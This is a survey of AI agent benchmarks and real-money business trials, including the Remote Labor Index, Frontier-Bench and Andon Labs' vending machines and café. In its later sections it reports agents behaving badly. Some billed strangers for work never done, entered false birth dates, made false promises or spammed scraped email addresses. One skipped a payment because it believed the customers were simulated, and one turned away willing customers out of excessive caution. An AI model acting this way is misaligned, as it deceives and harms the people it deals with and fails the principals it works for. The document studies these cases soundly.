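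### Era by Eon: exact answers from a generated company

AutoBuddy-Bench computes the correct outcomes from events that its generator created. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, use a similar approach for factual questions about a company's records. Their employer, Eon, also offers the simulated companies as an online service.

The generator takes an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of software products and a random seed. From these it creates one set of facts about employees, customers, deals, support tickets and calls. Simulators of 66 business products each show the part of these facts that the real product would hold. For example, a recorded sales call appears with its transcript in Gong, which stores calls, and as a logged activity in Salesforce, which tracks customers. Both entries come from the same underlying call, so they always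 agree.

Code then fills in question templates and computes the answers from the finished records. One question is how many minutes of recorded calls the company has had with the customer whose open deals are worth the most. The agent must find the customer in Salesforce and match its contacts to Gong by email address, because the two products use different IDs. The researchers exclude a question if two customers tie for first. A few questions need information that isn't in any system, and the right answer is to say so.

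Nine models answered 33 questions three times each. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 76.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini worst with 42.4%. Only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically reliable, all leads over GPT-5.4 Mini, so the test can hardly rank the better models. On average, the models were right 92.6% of the time when they only had to filter records, but only 3.7% when a question needed several linked lookups.

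The test's limits may explain much of these low scores. An agent had at most 25 turns and 40 tool calls per question and saw at most 8,000 characters of each result, which makes it difficult to add up every call in a company. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave a wrong answer. In ten of its 23 failures it said that an answerable question had no answer, and in the other 13 it produced no usable answer. No model found the median time to resolve a support ticket, which by Anthropic's rule of thumb is a reason to suspect the question or the limits first. Running the same questions with higher limits would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

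### What exactness costs

Computing the answers avoids the answer-key errors found in τ-bench, but it limits the test to questions with one correct answer that a program can check, which excludes most writing and judgement. The researchers also dropped 26 of 67 candidate questions that concerned documents and other unstructured material, which this version of the test did not make available. Agents also cannot change anything. Eon's *Era*, the product's website, acknowledges that the test is therefore incomplete for software that has to write data back.

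The data is tidier than a real company's where it affects the answers. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* that the generator plants flaws such as duplicates and empty fields in 3% of records. A second generator builds internal databases around a list of questions. It adds near misses, such as a failed job in the right region that someone has since deleted, to catch an agent that ignores one of a question's conditions. But it keeps inconsistent spellings and placeholder text out of the columns that determine the answers, so an agent never has to decide whether two differently spelled entries there mean the same thing, as it did with "Vortex Labs" in CoreCraft. The 33 questions do not cover these databases, so it is unknown how well the near misses work.

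Era's team is one of the few that measure realism. Their average score for 23 generated companies rose from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100 as they improved the generator. However, the generator and the score use the same table of target statistics, so a wrong target would make the data less realistic without lowering the score. Three of the 13 targets are estimates without a source. Many companies were also too small for some of the checks. Only four or five had enough data for the checks on individual fields and on how activity is spread across customers.

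A separate program checked the improved companies for signs of artificial data, such as numbered copies of names, and found none. Gruenbaum and colleagues note that this does not prove the data could pass for real. The text still comes from templates, and in one large company the most common line in the call transcripts appears 631 times.

A simulated company can have a messier past and still provide exact answers. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) generates data by simulating business events day by day. In its example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on the third day. This leaves an old copy of the sales table, a new table with blanks for the first two days, and a memo about the change. An agent asked about milk sales can then get the answer wrong by using the old table or counting the blanks as orders without milk. The researchers can check its answer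 against a hidden log of every event. However, they still choose which complications to include, whereas PharmaCo's tasks and records at least began in a real company.

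## Remote Labor Index and Frontier-Bench: sampling paid work or setting harder tasks

PharmaCo's records came from a real company, but two experts had to write its tasks. The Remote Labor Index instead uses jobs that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients, and tests whether an agent can deliver work as good as theirs. Frontier-Bench seeks out computer tasks that the best agents fail, so a score of 40% means something different on each test.

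### Projects that freelancers had already delivered

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data, assembled 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. In one, the agent gets five pictures of a pair of earbuds and must produce 3D models and five short animations for an advertising campaign. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

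The researchers judged 43 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to be suitable. They advertised in each category for people willing to sell samples of past work. They bought 550 projects from 358 freelancers, at an average of $41 per project, and kept fewer than half. A few dozen other projects came from the web or were commissioned.

This sample of paid work isn't random, because advertising once per category gives rare kinds of work the same chance of being included as common ones, and the freelancers chose which jobs to offer. The projects still resemble ordinary Upwork jobs in length, judging by 275 jobs from 60 randomly chosen freelancers.

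Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the Remote Labor Index physical work, teamwork, jobs that require talking to the client, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Within the remaining categories, they did not remove individual projects that models could solve.

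Leaving out writing made the scores lower than they would have been on a full sample. When scores are near zero, excluding one category can make a large difference. In an invented example, if writing made up 10% of projects and an agent completed 60% of those and 2.5% of the rest, it would score about 8% overall.

### Would a client accept it?

Human graders read the brief, examine the freelancer's work and the agent's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The agent's version must also satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. This is stricter than acceptance alone, since some clients would accept a slightly worse logo for a few dollars. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

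Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. A single overall judgement avoids that problem but depends more on the grader. They report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the grading is reliable when almost everything fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time.

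Their other checks are more useful. They reviewed every success, and two of them regraded work from 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected results. But a sample of 50 can't rule out that graders wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of the work, more than twice the best score at the time.

### From six projects to 99

The table compares results from the original paper with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The percentages imply the numbers of projects.

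| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

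In 2025, nearly all agents failed nearly every project, and the best agent completed four more than the worst. To tell the agents apart, Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare pairs of agents' results and say which was closer to a finished job. By that measure, Manus led Gemini 2.5 Pro by odds of about 1.8 to 1.

Many of the early failures were basic. Graders found corrupted or empty files in 17.6% of the results and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant watching a video or playing a game. The successes included two Halloween advertisements and several audio-editing jobs.

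The agents also had small budgets. An attempt cost $2.34 on average, and one harness stopped after an hour by default, though the typical freelancer had needed more than a working day. Some of the improvement since then may therefore come from better harnesses and longer runs.

The latest jump is still remarkable because Anthropic's score more than doubled in a little over two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates the release of the earlier model, Fable 5.1, to the start of September. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is far too large to be chance, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which could be chance.

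The Remote Labor Index began as a frontier test because freelance work was hard for agents, although individual projects were not chosen to defeat models. It is now a better test because each project gives about ten times as much information about the best agent as it did in October 2025, by the formula p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that an agent could take over 41% of remote work. The sample gives too much weight to rare kinds of work, and it omits the writing that agents do well and the dealings with clients that they may do badly. Counting projects also gives a $50 job the same weight as a $5,000 one. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value.

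### GDPval and the jobs that tests leave out

GDPval, from OpenAI, samples employees' work rather than freelance projects. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI has released 220 of them, and expert graders considered 89% of those well specified.

In October 2025, no agent exceeded 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, yet Mazeika and colleagues described models as already near human parity on the kinds of task in GDPval. The two tests sample different work. Much of GDPval is research and writing, which the Remote Labor Index mostly leaves out. GDPval's tasks are also shorter, and its experts choose the files for each one, a step that raised scores by about nine points in WorkWorlds. Both results can therefore be right, but neither shows how much professional work agents can do overall.

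In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the whole US labour market. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the job families and skills in the O*NET database, then compared the result with official employment and pay figures. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about 90% of them.

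Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but employ only 7.6% of US workers. The benchmarks include few tasks from other fields where people work mostly on computers. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of benchmark tasks. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of tasks, while architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%.

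The tasks also cover a narrow range of skills. Many involve finding information or working with computers, and few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to test designers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check.

GDPval had the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, with 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills. TheAgentCompany reached seven job families and 23 skills. The Remote Labor Index's count of five job families and seven skills may be low because Wang and colleagues could include only nine of its projects, as most are private.

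The study counts tasks, so a benchmark with 300 tasks weighs three times as much as one with 100, regardless of how many developers use it. The imbalance makes an average over these benchmarks useless as an estimate of how much American work agents can do. It matters less to a researcher looking for missing abilities, who need not cover every profession as long as the neglected ones don't require abilities that no test examines. Working with other people may be such an ability, and Wang and colleagues found that agents were worse at it than at self-contained work.

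### Frontier-Bench: keeping what agents fail

Frontier-Bench is the successor to Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents type instructions at a command line to compile programs, train models or repair servers. The new benchmark is not meant to match the labour market. Bharadwaj, Romero Calvo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier-Bench* that leading models were solving about half of the old tasks sooner than expected. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 82%.

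Frontier-Bench appeared in July 2026 as a community project, with Scale AI contributing more tasks than any other organisation. Each task runs in a sealed environment, and a program checks the computer's final state. The tasks range from software and security to scientific computing and finance. At launch, the best models solved fewer than 40% of them.

Its makers did filter tasks by testing them on agents. Reviewers read the records of failed runs and kept a task only if the agent had failed because of what Bharadwaj and colleagues call a genuine capability gap, rather than unclear instructions or a broken environment. This sensibly guards against the faulty tasks that spoiled early τ-bench scores, but it also means that at least one agent had failed every task included. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't name the agents or say how many times each one tried.

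Scale's team describes the failures as errors of judgement more than of execution. Agents chose a convenient method that did not fit the problem, or worked out a correct solution and then reasoned their way to a simpler, wrong one. The team does not report how often these errors occurred, and Scale ends its announcement by offering to sell similar data, so the examples are best used as leads for further study.

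The benchmark soon got a new name, which the community chose in a vote, according to Revelo's *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0*. Terminal-Bench's developers say they wanted the new version to be both harder and more representative of valuable work. More variety helps make it representative, but selecting tasks that agents fail makes it less so, because this removes the routine jobs that agents do well.

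In October 2026, Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* listed Claude Opus 5 first on Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 34.6%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was already out, and Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 64.8%. The two versions have different tasks and different leading models, so the difference between their top scores doesn't measure how much agents improved.

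### Agents' Last Exam: valuable and difficult at once

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) was meant to combine economic value with difficulty. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 professionals to submit projects that had taken them days or weeks. The resulting test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to music. Sun and colleagues contrast this with 16 fields for GDPval and 14 for the Remote Labor Index, but the comparison favours their test because they drew up the list of 55 fields for it.

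Programs grade about 93% of the kinds of task, and language models help with the rest. This makes grading cheap and repeatable, but it affects which tasks can be included. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because no program can determine whether the design is good. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. Copying a game tests many technical skills, but few clients pay for it.

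In one task, the agent must simulate how plastic flows into a mould and report pressures, times and weights. Claude Opus 4.7 navigated the specialist software but reported some estimates instead of values from a completed simulation, and scored 0.48 out of 1. In another task, Claude had to choose between two doctors' markings on each of nine chest X-rays. It examined only a few of the images closely and scored 0.33.

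The admission process does not appear to require that models fail a task. Engineers try out each task, and experts check that the reference answer is right and the passing standard is reasonable. Models did have some influence on tasks graded by language models, because the task writers drafted the grading questions with trial agents' mistakes in mind.

Sun and colleagues also sort the public tasks into tiers, and the agents' results by tier may matter more. In June 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the "Near-Term" tier, 22.7% of a tier chosen to cover every field, and none of the 38 tasks in the "Last-Exam" tier, where no agent passed more than one.

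Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier as the tasks on which most agents score 0%, but they do not say how they assigned tasks to it. If they did so after seeing the results, the near-zero scores would follow from the sorting and would not be an independent finding about agents, though they would still identify useful tasks for the future. Because most agents score 0%, the tier also cannot rank them yet.

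Agents also look weaker on the public tasks than on the full set. The public tasks include the entire Last-Exam tier, and the private tasks are easier on average. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a larger share of the full set than of the public tasks.

Sun and colleagues had language models classify Opus 4.7's failed runs, and they conclude that the main problem was a lack of specialist knowledge. Their figures only partly support this, since gaps in such knowledge explain 25% of the failures, while a poor choice of strategy explains 30% and giving up early 17%. The WorkWorlds and CoreCraft agents that stopped searching too soon suggest that an agent that gives up early may have the knowledge it needs.

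Scores have risen quickly since June. On the first version of the test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* gives 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer version has 122 public tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists these leaders as of November 2026:

| Model | Tasks passed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
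| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Only four tasks separate first place from fourth, so chance could explain the order. Opus 5.5 scored five points higher on the new version than on the old one, in the same harness and at the same effort setting. The change of tasks may have caused the increase, so anyone comparing the June and November figures directly could mistake it for progress.

### How keeping a model's failures distorts the ranking

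Suppose two models each solve 60% of 1,000 candidate tasks, and their successes are statistically independent. To make a harder test, a tester keeps only the 400 tasks that the first model failed. The first model then scores 0%, while the second solves 240 of the 400 and scores 60%, although the two are equally able.

Testing candidate tasks on both models treats the two models alike, but the same problem then arises with the next model. The table adds a third model, released later, that also solves 60% of the original tasks, independently of which ones the other two solve.

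| Tasks kept | Number | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Those the first model failed | 400 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Those at least one of the first two failed | 640 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Those both of the first two failed | 160 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

In the last two rows, the third model looks like a breakthrough even though nothing has improved. A test filtered by today's models can therefore exaggerate the progress of later models.

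The bias comes from tasks that only the model used as the filter fails. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, which reduces the bias. If the second model also fails 300 of the 400 tasks the first model failed, it scores 25% on the filtered test instead of 60%. If it fails exactly the same 400, both score 0%, and the comparison is fair but uninformative.

Some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose the first model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of another 500. In a single run it fails about 50 of the first group and 350 of the second. If it attempts those 400 again, it will solve about 150, or 37.5%. A second model with the same chances on every task would score about the same on those 400, so rerunning the first model makes this comparison fair. Rerunning it would not help if the first model had lasting weaknesses that the second did not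 share.

Filtering also concentrates faulty tasks. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates have wrong official answers and every model fails them, they make up 5% of the candidates but 12.5% of the 400 failures. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, screened for questions that leading models failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with wrong or physically impossible reference answers. Without a similar review of unfiltered questions, it is unclear how much the filter raised the share of faulty questions.

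Filtering can also affect easy tests. Suppose a tester collects questions that people find easy but that at least one model got wrong. Errors on this test could reveal real weaknesses, but not how often models fail easy questions in general, because the test leaves out those that no model got wrong. Models whose mistakes were used to choose the questions would also be at a disadvantage compared with other models.

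### Hard tests without the bias

The simplest remedy is to choose hard tasks without using a model. Testers can judge difficulty by the time a professional needed, the price a client paid or an expert's rating. The Remote Labor Index shows that this can produce a very hard test, but testers can't be sure in advance that it will. Tasks that are hard for people may also be easy for agents.

Testers who filter tasks by failure can limit the problems this causes by naming the models they used, leaving those models out of the ranking, and discarding the runs that selected the tasks. Using several models from different developers makes the test less dependent on one model's quirks, but as the table shows, it doesn't prevent a false jump when a new model arrives. Requiring a person to solve every task that all the models failed would remove many of the faulty ones.

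Another remedy is to keep some of the tasks that the filter would discard. In the example, the tester could keep all 400 tasks that the first model failed and a random 60 of the 600 it solved, counting each of those 60 ten times. The first model then scores 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The second solves about 240 of the 400 and 36 of the 60, which count as 360, so it also scores about 60%.

This would make the second model's score somewhat less precise, with a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 2.3 for 460 tasks drawn at random. But the random draw would contain only about 184 tasks that the first model failed, so a tester would have less than half as many to study for missing abilities.

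## Make Me a Million-Bench: businesses run with real money

Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, requires an agent to think of a business, set it up and win paying customers, using real money. Agents in the Remote Labor Index never had to find a client, because every project came with a brief. On 30 November, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, and the model with the smallest loss made no sales.

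### Twelve sales in 77 hours

According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website, a browser and email. The agents could start further agents to share the work, but they were supposed to manage without human help. The rules barred them from sending sales messages to strangers and required them to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

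The ban on approaching strangers protects the public, but it also rules out a cheap way to find a first customer. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the agents had to pay for advertising before they earned anything.

The table combines the result that Andon Labs published for each business with Faisal's revenue figures. Spending is revenue plus losses.

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Total revenue | Total spending |
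|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18, $254 | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95, $503 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130, $311 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 |

Most of Fable's revenue came from two businesses. One sold builders the energy-code reports they need for permits, and brought in $316 from four sales. The other sold same-day funeral programmes, and brought in $338 from two sales. The funeral business also had the largest loss of all 15, because it spent about $840.

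With only five businesses per model, the ranking is uncertain. The $113 gap between Astra and Fable has a standard error of about $88, so it could easily be due to chance, and so could the gap between Fable and Neon. Only Astra's lead over Neon is large enough to be fairly convincing.

### Why inaction won

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have lost nothing and beaten all 15 businesses. Andon Labs similarly described the winner as "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra's behaviour looks less deliberate, because it still spent $65 per business on advertising, which an agent that had decided not to trade would have no reason to do. Faisal reports that it would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. It also applied the delivery deadline so strictly that it rejected people who wanted to pay,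 in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time.

Astra may therefore have sold nothing by choice, out of excessive caution or because it was unable to sell, and the profit figure doesn't show which. The airline tasks in τ-bench had the same weakness, because they also rewarded doing nothing.

Vending-Bench 2 discourages idleness with a daily fee. A fee here would make an idle agent lose money, but it would not change the ranking, because every business would pay it. Reporting each model's revenue per dollar spent would help more. Fable earned back 41 cents of every dollar it spent, Neon 9 cents and Astra nothing. By that measure Fable is clearly the best of the three at selling, though still far from profitable.

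Make Me a Million-Bench has no human baseline, only a rough industry comparison. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. Its eleven sales therefore came from roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales, worth $1,640 at the same average price. That would nearly have covered Fable's spending of $1,711, before the cost of filling the extra orders. But a typical business has had more than three days to improve its website and collect reviews. If several competent people each got $1,000 and 77 hours under the same rules, most might lose money too. Andon Labs concludes that frontier models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Without a human baseline, it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the models and how much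 to the deadline.

A longer test would help Fable only if its losses came mainly from setup and early advertising mistakes, which the published totals don't list separately. If each dollar it spent kept bringing back 41 cents, Fable would lose more every week and Astra's lead would grow. Four of Fable's 11 sales also came from one business, Santa Picked Up, which could hardly have kept selling at that rate in January.

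The losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which may have been larger than the losses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven models each got $300 and a computer for 72 hours. Together, the models used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each. At the same rate, running a model for 77 hours would cost about $430 per business, more than any of Andon's three models lost on average.

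### Office vending machines

Andon Labs had tried real businesses before. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, it put a vending machine run by an AI agent in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The opening prompt, as published by Anthropic, closely resembles the one in the simulation. The agent must make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, goes bankrupt if its balance falls below $0, and can hire human helpers from Andon Labs at an hourly rate.

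Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year people probably couldn't do much better. This is his opinion of his own company's project, not a measured comparison. Andon also has a business reason to please the leading AI companies, because its main business is testing their models before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. The claim is still plausible, because an office machine has an easier job than a new online shop. The same people walk past it every day and can tell the agent what they want.

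Customers can also try to cheat the agent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where people tried to fool the agents several times a day at each site. Another machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked its agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

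### A café with no stove

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions from it through a chat program. Mona did much of the setup competently. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

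Mona handled the daily ordering badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

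In May, reporters disagreed about whether the café was succeeding. AP reported sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, but noted that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Landymore's 12 May headline described Mona as driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The pessimists were right about Gemini. Petersson said in a talk that summer that by early June it had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and taken in $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs.

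Andon then gave the job to GPT-5.5, and results improved a little. Petersson acknowledged that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is the better manager, because Gemini had run the café while newspaper coverage of the launch was bringing in unusual customers. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) recounts that when someone asked GPT-5.5 about the opening hours, it defended them by saying that sales were highest during those hours, even though the café was closed the rest of the time and could not have sold anything then.

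### Failures that the simulations had predicted

Several of these problems had already appeared in simulation. Hanna Petersson, who also works at Andon Labs, said Mona repeated purchases because old orders had dropped out of its limited context. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet likewise kept buying new products when it had stock in storage. Limited context doesn't explain the eggs, though. Mona apparently never checked what equipment the kitchen had, much as the agents in the iPhone test changed settings without checking related ones.

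Agents were also idle in Bottleneck Labs' test. Most chose to sleep for more than half of the 72 hours, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

Agents were also dishonest when the money was real. Bottleneck Labs told seven agents to make as much money as possible, and none of them earned anything. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. In Andon's test, Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. These cases weaken the argument that models lie in Vending-Bench only because they believe nobody is real, although some models clearly do reason that way. In one simulated run, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers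 are part of the simulation anyway".

### What only real people brought

The first Vending-Bench simulates customers with formulas, so they can't falsely claim a discount. A customer of the café emailed to say, "I've been given a 99% discount", and Gemini explained how to have a barista apply it at the till. GPT-5.5 was much harder to trick, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers in exchange for something free. Petersson thought the offer might have been worth accepting. GPT-5.5's suspicion would score well in a simulation where customers always lie, because there would be no genuine offers for it to refuse.

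Real websites also require information about who is behind an account. Terms of service and birth-date requirements stopped or delayed some agents before they had anything to sell, whereas a simulated business usually comes with its accounts already open.

The largest difference is that the simulated vending machine has customers from the first day, so the agent only has to stock what they like at a price they accept. GPT-6 Astra led the simulated ranking in September, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed no sales in five real businesses, partly because it turned willing customers away. Fable 5.2, which came twelfth in the simulation, made 11 of the 12 real sales. The models and conditions differ too much for a proper comparison, but a high score in a market with guaranteed customers is weak evidence that an agent can attract customers itself.

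Vending-Bench 2 already includes problems that Andon Labs had with its real machines, such as refund demands, and the company could also add false discounts and identity forms. Demand for a new product is harder to add, because the designers would have to guess how many people want, say, a funeral programme within a day, and the agent would be tested on that guess.

### The case for open-world evaluations

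Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) make a general case for tests like these in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify, grade automatically and train for, and that take little time and money to run. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how well an agent trained on such tasks would do at work, and understate the ability of an agent that needs more time or money than they allow. They propose supplementing benchmarks with *open-world evaluations*, which are long, messy, real-world tasks on which researchers assess agents by closely reading a few runs.

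In their first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. Kapoor and colleagues took this as an early warning that agents could flood the store with spam, and told Apple a month before publishing the result. A single success was enough to support the warning because it showed that an agent could get an app published with little help. A failure would have been much weaker evidence, since a different prompt or a second attempt might have worked.

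Make Me a Million-Bench fits the definition only in part. It takes place in the real world, but it ranks models by a single number, and five businesses per model are too few for that. If results kept varying as much as they did in December, Andon would need about two dozen businesses per model to have a good chance of confirming a gap as large as the one between Astra and Fable. The agents' actions, such as Astra's refusal to accept terms of service, are more informative than the ranking and don't depend on averages.

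Nobody can repeat the test exactly either. Another run in March would have different shoppers and advertising prices, and some customers might have read about the first run.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for short tests than for long ones. The 15 businesses lost $2,742 plus an unpublished computing bill, and the total is probably less than the $18,000 spent on the WorkWorlds study. Between early March and late June 2026, the balance of Andon's shop in San Francisco fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, largely because of rent. The shop's computing cost $15,744, nearly as much as its total revenue of $17,194.

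The most serious objection concerns people who never agreed to take part. Willison complains that the café took up the time of suppliers and the police, who handle outdoor seating permits in Sweden. He wants a person to check what an agent sends to outsiders. In Bottleneck Labs' test, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The company voided the false invoices and shut down the accounts, but the recipients had already had to deal with the messages.

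Andon's ban on approaching strangers would have prevented much of this. Willison's check would prevent more, but it would also change the test, because a reviewer who stops a false invoice protects the agent from the consequences. Researchers could account for that by recording each blocked message and counting it as if the agent had sent it.

### Replaying one real moment

Andon Labs has also tried to make real events repeatable by copying an agent's whole history at a chosen moment and continuing in simulation. In one case, a radio station run by Gemini had played "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis, at a listener's request. Andon replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

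A model that would play the song one time in ten could still refuse 25 times out of 25, but 25 refusals are far better evidence than a single broadcast. The copied history should also make the agent less likely to suspect a test, at least at first, because everything it remembers really happened. The method works best for a single decision like this one. If the agent carries on for days after the copy, someone has to invent the listeners' replies, and the test gradually becomes an ordinary simulation.

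## How the designs compare, and when a failure shows a missing ability

Tests in real businesses show what simulations leave out, but researchers cannot repeat the same week of trade, so most still have to choose a simulated design. The table compares the main environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | What plays the world | Measure of success | Baseline | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
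| TheAgentCompany | Office tasks at a software firm | Working office programs, with a language model as colleagues | Checkpoints, with extra credit for finishing | No human score | 48% of tasks (2025) |
| τ-bench | Customer service under a written policy | Databases and rules, with a language model as customer | Final state of the database, over repeated runs | Do-nothing agent | 99% in telecom, 51% in banking |
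| CoreCraft | Customer support at a parts retailer | Database and search tools | Every criterion in a rubric | No human score | 81% of tasks |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a vending machine for a year | Formulas for sales, language models for suppliers | Final bank balance | Calculated estimate of a good strategy | About 26% of that estimate |
| CEO-Bench | Runs a start-up for 500 days | Formulas | Final cash in the best of three runs | Program with fixed prices and budgets | 80% of the program's cash |
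| WorkWorlds | Writes documents for sign-off | Rewritten records of a real company | Share of rubric criteria | No human score | 80% of criteria |
| AutoBuddy-Bench | Finds and completes outstanding work | Generated company records | Changes to the workspace | No human score | 70 points out of 100 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Nothing, as the brief and files are fixed | Human graders | The freelancer's own work | 41% of projects |
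| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks at a command line | Working software | Program that checks the final state | No human score | 65% of tasks |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Starts a business | Real customers and websites | Profit after 77 hours | An idle agent would lose nothing | No business made a profit |

Only the Remote Labor Index compares agents directly with work that professionals delivered. For most of the other tests, nobody knows how much higher agents could score, because no one has measured how well a competent person would do or how many of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks.

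### Rules, goals and ceilings

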